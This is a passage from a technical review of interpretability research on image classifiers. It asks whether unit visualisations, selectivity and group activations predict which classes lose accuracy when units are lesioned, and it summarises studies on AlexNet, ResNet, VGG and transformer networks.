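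The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet, another name for Inception-V1, had the highest average. The occlusion experiment thus used an architecture whose units are unusually easy to interpret, and its modest 67% may not hold for more accurate networks.

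The examples and photographs in this test both come from the extremes of the unit's range, so a unit can score close to 1 just because its top images look alike and differ from its bottom ones. The Monarch neuron would probably score very high. The score also doesn't depend on whether the network uses the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its average score was already above chance before training began, apparently because many units responded to colour. An untrained network cannot classify anything, so removing one of those units could not take away any real ability, however clear the unit's pictures are.

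### Whether synthetic images pass through the usual units

Synthetic images pose another problem because they are unlike anything the network was trained on. A synthetic image of a cat may activate the "cat" unit through different earlier units than a photograph of a cat does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in Inception-V1, using units in the output layer because their function is known.

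They ran each class's synthetic image and natural photographs of the class through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. For each layer, they calculated how well the two sets of activations agreed in rank order. They scaled the results so that 1 is the agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes.

The result was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for photographs of cats were no more similar to those for the synthetic cat than to those for photographs of flowers or pizzas. Agreement rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in low-level details such as edges, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Agreement in the late layers also does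 not prove that the signals arrived by the same route.

Class accuracy depends on how the network handles photographs. If a researcher used a synthetic image of a cat to find the earlier units that the "cat" score depends on, the network might hardly use many of those units for photographs of cats, and lesioning them might not harm the class. This objection does not apply to maximally activating photographs, which are natural images. The check also covers only one network and one way of generating the images.

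Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a visualisation can be guaranteed to be reliable. In their formal version, a visualisation supplies the image on which a unit's activation $f$ is highest, the image on which it is lowest, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer must predict $f(x)$ for any other image $x$. Someone who ignores both images and always answers with the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than

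$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2} .$$

The theorem states that a viewer who knows only that $f$ is computed by a neural network cannot guarantee a smaller error, however they read the visualisation. For every such function, there is another with the same visualisation for which the prediction is off by at least this much on some image. The viewer cannot even be sure whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

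Knowing more about the unit seldom helps. Suppose a viewer knows that the activation is a weighted sum of two inputs, the amount of bed and the amount of pillow in the picture, each between 0 and 1. Consider two possible units:

$$f_1 = 0.9\,\text{bed} + 0.1\,\text{pillow}, \qquad f_2 = 0.1\,\text{bed} + 0.9\,\text{pillow} .$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ reach their maximum of 1 when bed and pillow are fully present and their minimum of 0 when neither is, so their visualisations are identical. But on a bed without a pillow, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. Only constants and straight-line functions of a single input, among the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues considered, allow accurate prediction from the visualisations. A viewer who knows that the activation can change only slowly between similar images can at least tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

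The theorem concerns what visualisations can guarantee, so it does not show that they usually mislead. Training may rarely produce the function that misleads the viewer. Researchers also look at more than two images, and each additional one rules out some functions. The theorem does explain why a visualisation's success must depend on facts about trained networks, which only experiments can establish.

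Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show unrelated content while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary images. They still recommend using visualisations, always alongside other evidence such as dataset images, to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### Units that respond to an absence

Some units are most active when a particular thing is missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, explain how this arises. A unit receives a positive weight from an earlier unit that detects one feature and a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects another. In the simplest case its activation is

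$$h = \max(0,\; a - b),$$

where $a$ is the strength of, for example, the features of a Border Collie, and $b$ the strength of the features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. The top images have a high $a$ and a $b$ near zero, so they show Border Collies. A viewer cannot tell from them that Leonberger features suppress the unit, because those features are missing from the top images of any unit that ignores Leonbergers as well.

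To find out whether trained networks contain such units, Hesse and colleagues collected the 100 images that most activate each unit in the last layer before the class scores. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, either random or taken from whatever activated the unit least, into a corner of each image and measured the activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
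|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, pasting a random patch over one corner of an image lowered the average activation by 10%, while pasting a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. Most of the larger drop must come from what the patch showed, because the rest of the image was unchanged and a random patch had a much smaller effect.

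Hesse and colleagues also looked at units that matter for particular classes. Such a unit often responded to features of that class and was suppressed by features of a closely related one, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger. The researchers inspected these cases by eye and did not count them, so how common the pattern is remains unclear.

Reading the pictures too broadly would lead a forecaster to name too many classes. Someone who sees a page of Border Collies might expect the unit to respond to large, long-haired dogs in general and might list the Leonberger among the harmed classes. If the unit's activation is zero on Leonbergers, a zero lesion cannot affect them, although a mean lesion could, as with class D in the four-class example.

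As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues propose showing the least activating images next to the most activating ones. Researchers have to rank the images by the unit's value before the ReLU, because afterward an image that suppresses the unit and one that is merely irrelevant to it both give zero.

### Descriptions written by a program

A forecaster could start from a short description in words instead of a page of pictures. LINE, the source of the weightlifting example, writes such descriptions automatically. It starts with a list of ImageNet classes and the unit's average activation on pictures of each. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one concept that summarises the best three, and the concept with the highest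 score becomes the description. For a quarter of the units, on average, the winning concept was one the language model had added.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other systems on six combinations of network and training data. One measure was the probability that a generated picture of the described concept activates the unit more than a reference image does. LINE averaged 0.95, and the best of the other systems averaged 0.84. But this measure covers only pictures of the concept, while premise 1 is about ordinary images.

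A second, more relevant measure is the correlation, across a whole dataset of photographs, between the unit's activation and a separate model's rating of how well each photograph fits the description. LINE again had the highest average, but it was only 0.047. Low values are partly expected, because most photographs are unrelated to any given description and the separate model makes errors. Even so, a correlation this small gives little basis for predicting a unit's activation on an arbitrary class.

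LINE has the same bias as top images, because it searches for whatever activates the unit most. Its description of unit 1255 was "weightlifting", which leaves out the pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this bias among the method's limits and suggest keeping several of the highest-scoring concepts as the description. The method is also slow when there are many units to describe. In specialised fields such as medical imaging, the language model and the image generator may lack the relevant concepts.

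The researchers tested a few of the descriptions by using an image-editing model to remove the described object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the corresponding units almost to zero. Altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit. This is stronger evidence than a match between a description and the top images, because it shows that the unit responds to the object itself and not just to its usual surroundings. In other cases the model failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so the researchers could not tell whether the description was wrong or the edit was flawed.

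## What removing single units does to individual classes

Knowing exactly what a unit responds to is not enough to predict which classes its removal will harm. That also depends on whether the unit's activity supports the classes that activate it (premise 2) and whether the network can perform well without that support (premise 3). Researchers test both premises at once by removing units one at a time and measuring the network's performance again. Morcos et al. (2018) and Zhou et al. (2018) both did this and seemed to disagree about whether selective units matter, mostly because Morcos et al. measured performance over all classes together, while Zhou et al. measured it for each class separately.

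### Selectivity for each class

Both teams use the class selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues calculate it only for the class on which a unit's mean activation is highest. Zhou and colleagues calculate it for every class, comparing the unit's mean activation on that class with its mean over all the others.

The unit in the four-class example had activations of 10, 6, 1 and 0 on classes A, B, C and D. For A, the mean over the other classes is (6 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.33, so the selectivity is (10 − 2.33)/(10 + 2.33), or about 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.24 for B, −0.68 for C and −1 for D. Selectivity always ranks the classes in the same order as the mean activations, because a unit's selectivity for a class rises with its mean activation on that class. Someone using selectivity to predict which class the removal will harm would therefore pick A, although the zero lesion in that example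 harmed only B.

### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured the effect on the whole test set, mainly by the test loss, which rises when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class, even if the predicted class stays the same. They calculated the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and the damage from removing them.

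In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095, so removing selective units did very slightly more harm than removing others. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm. In the ResNet-50, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing non-selective ones. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry some information about many classes, and found similar results.

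In a blog post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons. Morcos and colleagues did not measure the damage to a unit's preferred class, so their experiments don't show that a network recognises cats just as well after losing its cat neuron. A selective unit could be crucial to its own class and still look no more important than other units in an average over all classes.

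Later work has confirmed the overall result. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) removed more and more channels from parts of a ResNet-50, either in order of selectivity or at random. Accuracy, again measured over all classes, fell less when the most selective channels were removed first.

### The damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, on both ImageNet and Places. They removed single units, measured how much accuracy dropped for each class, and recorded each unit's largest drop.

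In the three convolutional layers plotted for the Places AlexNet, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the 256 units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the class "waterfall", after the removal of a unit whose top images show waterfalls. Removing that unit also reduced accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring".

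The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will be above zero even if a lesion has nothing to do with any particular class. If a lesion changed answers at random, so that in each class of 200 images an average of four went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the worst-hit class would typically lose a net eight or nine images, or about 4 points. A 10-point drop is 20 images, far more than these random changes would typically produce. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the same rate of random changes would produce a largest drop of about 10 points. A 10-point drop on ImageNet is therefore much weaker evidence that a unit matters to a class.

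Zhou and colleagues found that, in the Places AlexNet, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a smaller drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a larger drop in accuracy on the class it harmed most. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard the two sets of results as compatible.

They compared selectivity with three other attributes:

- Class correlation is the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability that the network assigns to a class. It was about as closely related to the largest class drop as selectivity was.
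- Concept alignment is the overlap between a unit's active regions and labelled regions for each of 1,198 visual concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. Its relationship with the largest class drop was weaker. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. It predicted both the overall drop and the largest class drop, but it contains no information about classes, so it cannot help anyone name the harmed one.

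These correlations concern how much removing a unit harms its worst-hit class, but they don't show which class that is. A unit that responds much more strongly to waterfalls than to other classes would still fit the correlation if removing it mostly harmed fountains.

### Units compared with random mixtures

Perhaps removing *any* small part of a layer's activity would harm a few classes badly. To check this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation, which re-expresses a layer's activations as an equal number of mixtures of all the units. Nothing is lost, because the inverse rotation recovers the original activations. They then set one mixture to zero before rotating back. If $h$ is the list of activations and $r$ the list of the mixture's weights, scaled to length 1, this changes the activations to

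$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r .$$

The comparison is fair in how much activity it removes. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so removing a mixture takes away as much squared activity as removing a unit, averaged over all mixtures and all units. But a waterfall unit has most of its activity on a few kinds of image, while a random mixture's activity is spread over more kinds because it contains a little of every unit.

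Removing single units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing arbitrary mixtures of units did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of convolutional layers of the ResNet-18. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The damage from removing a unit is therefore more class-specific than the damage from removing an arbitrary mixture, which is a good reason to study single units. The control doesn't rule out that removing some carefully chosen mixture would have an even more class-specific effect.

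### Predicting the most damaged class

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's attributes reveal the class that its removal harms most. Of their experiments, this is the closest to the forecaster's task. They trained five AlexNets on Places from different random starting weights and found the class most damaged by removing each conv5 unit. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict that class from a list of values for the unit, such as its selectivity for each class. They fitted it on the units of three networks and tested it on the units of the other two.

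| Attribute used | Accuracy | Correct units out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 38.08% | 195 |
| Class correlation | 38.28% | 196 |
| Concept alignment | 38.67% | 198 |
| Average of the three predictions | 39.06% | 200 |

The last column follows from the percentages, since two networks have 2 × 256 = 512 conv5 units. Zhou and colleagues write that concept alignment outperforms the other two attributes, but its lead in that column is only two or three units.

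Guessing uniformly among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, or for one or two of the 512 units. The classifiers did about 140 times better, but they were still wrong for more than three in five units, so someone who used them instead of removing the unit would usually name the wrong class.

Uniform guessing is also a weak baseline. Some classes may be the most damaged for many different units, for instance because the network recognises them only by narrow margins. If "waterfall" were the most damaged class for 5% of the units, always answering "waterfall" would score 5% without any information about the unit. Zhou and colleagues don't report the best score that always naming the same class could achieve. To explain the whole result, one class would have to be the most damaged for about 195 of the 512 units, which seems unlikely. But the advantage over a sensible baseline is probably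 smaller than 140-fold.

The classifiers had also learned from the results of 768 lesions in networks with the same design and training data, information that a person looking at pictures would lack. They could learn, for example, that removing units active on hotel rooms usually does more harm to some other class. The 38% is therefore not the accuracy of naming the class with the highest activation. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, note that the damaged class in these experiments was not always the one for which the unit was selective. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the two coincided, although that would be the most direct test of inferring damage from activations.

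In other ways the test was stricter than a forecaster might need. With 768 training examples for 365 classes, the classifier saw about two per class, and it could only name classes that were the most damaged for some unit in the training set. Naming the second most damaged class also counted as wrong, so "bedroom" would have been a mistake for the bed unit even though bedrooms lost 15 points. And if a unit's largest drop is only 3 or 4 points, which class it damages most may be mostly chance. A better classifier, or a score that gave credit for naming any badly harmed class, could well give a more favourable result.

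Zhou and colleagues' statement that the most damaged classes match the pictures "very well" is their own judgement of the examples they display, not a result of this test. In one example, the unit's top images show trade signs on a white background, and removing the unit harmed "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". All three often carry lettering, so the connection is easy to see afterwards. Few people would have picked them in advance, though, because many other objects in ImageNet carry lettering too.

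### The effect of dropout and batch normalisation

How much a class depends on one unit also varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the Places AlexNet with dropout on the channels of conv5, which switched off a random half of the channels for each batch of training images. Its accuracy was 2% lower than the original's, but removing any one conv5 unit did far less harm to the class it affected most.

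One would expect this, because a network can't rely on one channel alone to recognize waterfalls if that channel is missing half the time during training. Morcos and colleagues found that their digit networks tolerated the removal of units up to roughly the fraction that dropout had switched off during training, and one unit out of 256 is far below half. In Zhou and colleagues' network, however, single units in conv4, the layer before, became more important to their worst-hit classes, so the dependence had partly moved to a layer without dropout.

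Dropout also greatly reduced the number of conv5 units that matched a visual concept. Severe class damage declined along with these interpretable units, which is some evidence that the two are connected, but it comes from only one pair of networks.

Zhou and colleagues also added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the largest drops in class accuracy became smaller in every layer. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks with batch normalisation have less selective channels and lose less accuracy when many channels are removed. However, the lesions may have differed between the two networks, since setting a filter's weights and bias to zero does not always silence a channel with batch normalisation.

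The 50-point loss from removing the waterfall unit occurred in an AlexNet without batch normalisation. ResNets use batch normalisation as standard, so it would be unwise to expect such losses from removing single units in later convolutional networks.

### Choosing units by the damage they do

A class may depend on several units, so Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sequence. At each step they chose the unit whose removal lowered the accuracy of a given class the most. Five such removals lowered a class's accuracy by an average of about 28 points across all classes of the Places AlexNet, and ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

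Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a VGG-16 trained on Places, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they removed the layer's units one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal harmed that class. They used training images for the ranking and validation images to measure the final results. Some units will look important on any one set of images by luck, so using the same images for both steps would exaggerate the damage.

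For "ski resort", the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when Bau and colleagues removed or kept the most important units. The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes (guessing gives 50%), and the last column is ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes.

| Units in the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
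|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network's accuracy on ski resorts was 31.4 points above guessing. Removing 4 units eliminated more than half of this margin, and removing 20 eliminated nearly nine tenths. With only those 20 units left, the network kept almost nine tenths of the margin but could hardly recognise anything other than ski resorts. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

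Removing the 20 ski resort units also harmed other classes. Overall accuracy, which is the average across the 365 classes, fell by 0.7 points, so the class drops must add up to about 0.7 × 365 ≈ 256 points. "Ski resort" can account for at most 100 of these, so the other classes lost a net total of well over 100 points. A complete forecast would have to include which of these other classes lose accuracy.

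Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors in this layer are not spurious and that each unit is important to a specific set of classes. Their experiment is strong evidence that the network's ability to recognise a class depends on a small share of the layer's units. It is much weaker evidence about whether a unit's activations can show which classes its removal will harm, because Bau and colleagues started with a class and had to remove units to find the important ones. A forecaster would have to name the classes from the unit's activations.

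Bau and colleagues report that the units important to a class are mostly positively correlated with it, meaning they tend to be more active on images of that class. This supports premise 2 in only one direction. Even if every unit that matters for recognizing ski resorts is active on them, many other units might be just as active without mattering.

They also found that the units which best match a visual concept are important to many classes, while units important to one class or none are harder to interpret. A unit counts as important to a class if it is among the top four for that class. With 365 classes, 512 units share 4 × 365 = 1,460 top-four places, so the average unit is important to almost three classes. A viewer who sees snow in every top image of a unit should therefore expect removing that unit to affect several snowy scenes. The ranking is relative, so every class has four most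 important units, even a class that is hardly affected by the removal of any one of them.

### Newer networks

AlexNet, VGG-16 and the ResNets date from 2012 to 2015. Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements of how much removing single units lowers class accuracy in vision transformers.

The closest evidence is indirect. *ReMem* (2025) looked for the neurons that most affect the output of a transformer trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. In the later fully connected layers, these neurons were highly predictive of an image's class. *ReMem* suggests that single neurons, or a few together, may act as experts for different classes. If so, removing neurons from those layers might mostly harm a few classes, as it did in AlexNet. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) and *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), which studied an audio model, found that removing neurons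 tied to a class affects that class. But both removed whole groups of neurons, so the contribution of any one neuron is unknown.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided lesions and changed the training instead. A network normally learns by reducing its classification loss, the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. They added a term for selectivity:

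$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean class selectivity} .$$

The mean covers the channels of the network's hidden layers. If $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss and the network learns to be less selective, while a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. The experiments used 20 copies of each network for each setting, trained on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

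| Network and data | Selectivity divided by about | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1 point |

Training for more selectivity harmed every network. In the ResNet-18, even the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested lowered accuracy significantly, and $\alpha$ = 5 lowered it from about 52% to about 25%.

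Training with the new penalty could have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of reducing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the training had reduced selectivity.

The results show that a convolutional network can classify images well without very selective units, but not that a network which already has such units can lose them without harm. An AlexNet trained against selectivity might recognise waterfalls from many weakly selective units, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues lesioned lost 50 points on waterfalls when they removed one unit.

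Leavitt and Morcos also criticise single-unit lesions because redundancy can make important information look unimportant. This is a serious problem when studying what a network needs to work, but not when studying only which classes a particular lesion harms, because if other units take over, the class is unharmed.

Their networks would still make a good test for forecasters. Removing a unit with almost the same mean activation on every class can harm some classes more than others, because the unit's outgoing weights and the margins differ between classes. The class means would then barely help predict which classes are harmed most. Measuring the accuracy drop for each class in networks trained with different values of $\alpha$ would show whether damage becomes more even as selectivity falls or just harder to predict.

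## What removing groups of similar units does

Removing one unit usually changes few of a network's answers, so it can be hard to tell whether a class depends on the unit or lost a few correct answers by chance. Removing many units that respond to the same kind of picture does far more damage, which makes any pattern easier to see. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reports what seems to be the most direct test so far of whether activations predict this damage. The study used a neural network to explore how areas of the human brain that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words could arise.

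### Finding and removing the groups

Prince and colleagues trained an AlexNet on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet without class labels, so the network had no information about which photographs showed faces, dogs or anything else. In this self-supervised training, the network processes two distorted copies of each photograph. The training adjusts the weights so that the two copies produce similar outputs and each output unit carries different information from the others.

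To find selective units, the researchers used a set of pictures that neuroscientists use to locate selective areas in the brain. It contains 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective if its activation was significantly higher on faces than on each of the other five kinds of picture. They chose body, scene and word units in the same way, so no unit could belong to two groups. In the convolutional layers, they treated every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, so a lesion could silence a channel in the middle of the picture and leave it active at the edges.

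In fc6, the first fully connected layer, the four groups together made up 35.7% of the 4,096 neurons, or about 1,460. In an untrained network, 14.6% of the neurons in this layer passed the same test, but their preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures, as those in the trained network did.

The network had no class outputs, so the researchers froze it and trained a final layer to score the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They penalised large weights in this layer so that each class score depended on few units, but an ordinary final layer led to the same conclusions. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. A lesion therefore lowers accuracy only by pushing the right class out of the top five for some images. The intact network's top-5 accuracy averaged 61.5% across the classes.

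They then set all the units of one group to zero in all seven ReLU layers and measured the accuracy on each class again. They had not used ImageNet's photographs to choose the groups.

### The most damaged classes

| Group removed | Classes that lost the most accuracy |
|---|---|
| Face units | several dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body units | animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene units | certain places, large objects |
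| Word units | insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten classes it hurt most by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. To avoid exaggerating the damage, Prince and colleagues picked the ten classes using one half of the validation images and measured the losses on the other half.

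The four lesions harmed different classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the correlation between the losses from two lesions averaged 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. In single-unit experiments, a few classes with narrow margins might be the most damaged whichever unit is removed. If that were the main reason for the damage here, the same classes would have suffered under all four lesions and the correlations would have been clearly positive.

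### How well activation predicted the damage

Prince and colleagues expected a class to lose more accuracy the more it activates the removed group. For each class, they averaged the group's activation in the intact network over that class's 50 validation images and compared this average with the change in accuracy after the lesion. The correlation averaged −0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Because a loss of accuracy is a negative change, this means that classes with higher activation tended to lose more accuracy.

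Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between classes that a straight-line prediction from activation accounts for:

$$(-0.57)^2 \approx 0.32 ,$$

or about a third. Outgoing weights and margins, which activations do not reveal, probably account for much of the rest. Two other things limit the correlation. With 50 images per class, each measured drop contains some chance variation, and a class that the intact network gets right only 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, however strongly it activates the group.

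What is a correlation of this size worth to a forecaster? Suppose that activations and accuracy drops follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.57. If we pick two classes at random, the one with the higher activation then has the larger drop with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.57}{\pi} \approx 0.69 ,$$

compared with 0.5 for guessing. Under the same assumption, the class with the highest activation of all 1,000 has roughly a 30% chance of being among the ten most damaged, compared with 1% for a random class. The real data are unlikely to be so regular, so both figures are only rough guides. They suggest a forecast that is much better than chance and still often wrong about any particular class.

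As a control, the researchers removed random groups with the same number of units in each layer. The damage then hardly varied between classes, and its correlation with activation dropped to nearly zero. A large random group contains units with many different preferences, so its average activation should also be similar for every class, leaving little variation in either measure to correlate. The control shows that removing many units is not enough to produce the pattern and that the units must also share a preference.

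The result also held when the researchers chose the units differently. For the face units, the correlation was −0.61 with the original selection, and it was still −0.61 when a unit had to be at least twice as active on faces as on any other category. It was −0.54 when they removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, and −0.60 when they removed only the face units in fc6.

All these correlations come from zero lesions in one AlexNet, and the same activations might predict the damage from mean lesions less well.

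### A group's name and its activation on every class

Someone who knows only that a group consists of "face units" has much less information than went into these correlations. ImageNet has no class for faces, and Prince and colleagues write that it "was not obvious a priori" which classes each lesion would affect most. A careful forecaster might guess that removing face units would harm "seat belt", because photographs of seat belts often show the people wearing them, but hardly anyone would expect removing word units to harm insect classes.

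Prince and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the insect result. One is that ImageNet may contain too few letters and words for the effect to show up elsewhere. The other is that letters and insects are both made up of thin lines. For the second, Prince and colleagues cite evidence that a reading-related area of the human brain responds more strongly to insects than to chairs or cars. They proposed both explanations after seeing the damage.

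A forecaster who had the group's mean activation on all 1,000 classes could rank the classes by it without needing an explanation. If insects activate the word units strongly, they will rank near the top, whatever the reason. The correlation of −0.57 measures how good this kind of forecast is. The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show how well people can predict the damage from the group's name or from pictures of what activates it.

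Margins, as well as activation, may help explain the harm to dog breeds. Dogs have faces, but ImageNet also has more than a hundred breeds that look much alike, so the network probably recognises many of them by a narrow margin. A moderate loss of support could then push the right breed out of the top five. The study did not measure margins, so this is a conjecture.

A name such as "face-selective" means only that a unit is more active on faces than on the other pictures in the test. One such unit can be nearly as active on a dog, while another is not active on it at all. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, looked for face, body and scene units in 35 trained networks and found that the units they identified for each category depended heavily on which test pictures they used. The face units in these networks also distinguished human from animal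 faces more sharply than the brain's face area does. A forecaster therefore cannot safely use knowledge of the brain to fill gaps in a unit's description.

In a small experiment, removing two groups of units harmed different classes, although the same name fit both groups equally well. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used activations in fc6 of an AlexNet to predict the average response of the face area in one person's brain to photographs. They fitted two statistical models, one of which could use only positive weights. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each model, the researchers then removed the 1% of units with the largest weights, or about 41 units.

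The class accuracy drops from the two lesions had a correlation of only 0.149. With the positive-weight model, the most damaged classes included "trombone" and "balance beam", whose photographs contain faces. With the other model, they included "container ship" and "pole". A likely reason is that a model with negative weights can use a unit that is active on ships and inactive on faces. Such a unit is not a face unit, but its inactivity helps predict the face area's strong response to a face.

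### Groups that no category defines

Prince and colleagues chose their groups by category, which may have made class-specific damage more likely. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used an algorithm to form the groups. It divides the units so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. The strength of a link is the size of the weight between two units in one version, and the squared correlation between their activations in the other. They split each group by layer, removed one layer's part at a time, and compared the effect with that of removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

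To see whether a lesion harmed some classes more than others, they calculated the *class range*, the largest class accuracy drop minus the smallest:

$$\text{range} = \max_k d_k - \min_k d_k .$$

A lesion has a range of 30 if one class loses 30 points and the others lose none, but a range of 0 if every class loses 30 points, even though that ruins the network.

The *visualisation score* measures whether the units of a group respond to the same features. The researchers optimised a single image to maximise the sum of the absolute values of the units' activations before the ReLU, and the score is the highest sum they reached. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features, because units that need quite different features would give a low one.

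The table shows how often the groups had significantly more high values than random groups. Each row covers five networks, from small ones for handwritten digits to large ones for ImageNet, and four ways of forming the groups.

| Measure | Significant results |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy drop | 19 of 20 |
| Class range | 2 of 20 |
| Visualisation score | 15 of 20 |

The groups thus often shared features and often mattered to the network, but removing them rarely singled out particular classes. Both significant results for class range came from networks trained on CIFAR-10, with groups formed by weights. Even there, only some groups had an unusually wide range, and the average group had a narrower range than random ones. In the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing the groups lowered overall accuracy more than removing random groups did, but the class range was very roughly 20 to 35% narrower,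 meaning the damage was spread more evenly across classes.

Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups perform coherent tasks that are not specific to any one class. A group that responds to fur or curved edges would be an example, because many classes depend on such features. Someone who saw a clear, consistent picture for such a group could easily expect its removal to harm fewer classes than it does.

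These results do not contradict the correlation that Prince and colleagues found. Hod and colleagues never compared the damage to each class with the group's activation on that class, and activations can predict the damage well even when a lesion harms many classes. Their grouping also treats positive and negative correlations alike. A unit that is active on dogs and one that is active whenever there is no dog have a strong negative correlation, and squaring it produces a strong link. Removing both units could harm dogs and everything else. The visualisation score has a similar weakness. It counts a strongly negative value before the ReLU as much as a strongly positive one, although the unit outputs zero when the value is negative.

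Networks trained without regularisation may be an exception. Hod and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10, and in three of the four ways of grouping units, the average class range was wider than for random groups, by about 16% at most. However, the paper reports identical numbers for these networks in its lesion and visualisation results. One set is presumably a copying error, so the exception is uncertain.

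### Units for emotions and sounds

In two other studies, researchers removed groups of units chosen for their response to a category. They then tested whether accuracy fell on that same category, so each group's name already suggested which class to check.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for channels that respond to the emotional content of photographs. They used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and two picture collections, IAPS and NAPS, that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. They counted a channel as selective for pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures if it preferred the same kind in both collections. The researchers first discarded the 20% of channels with the weakest preferences, then replaced the network's last layer with two outputs, such as "pleasant" and "not pleasant", and trained only this new layer.

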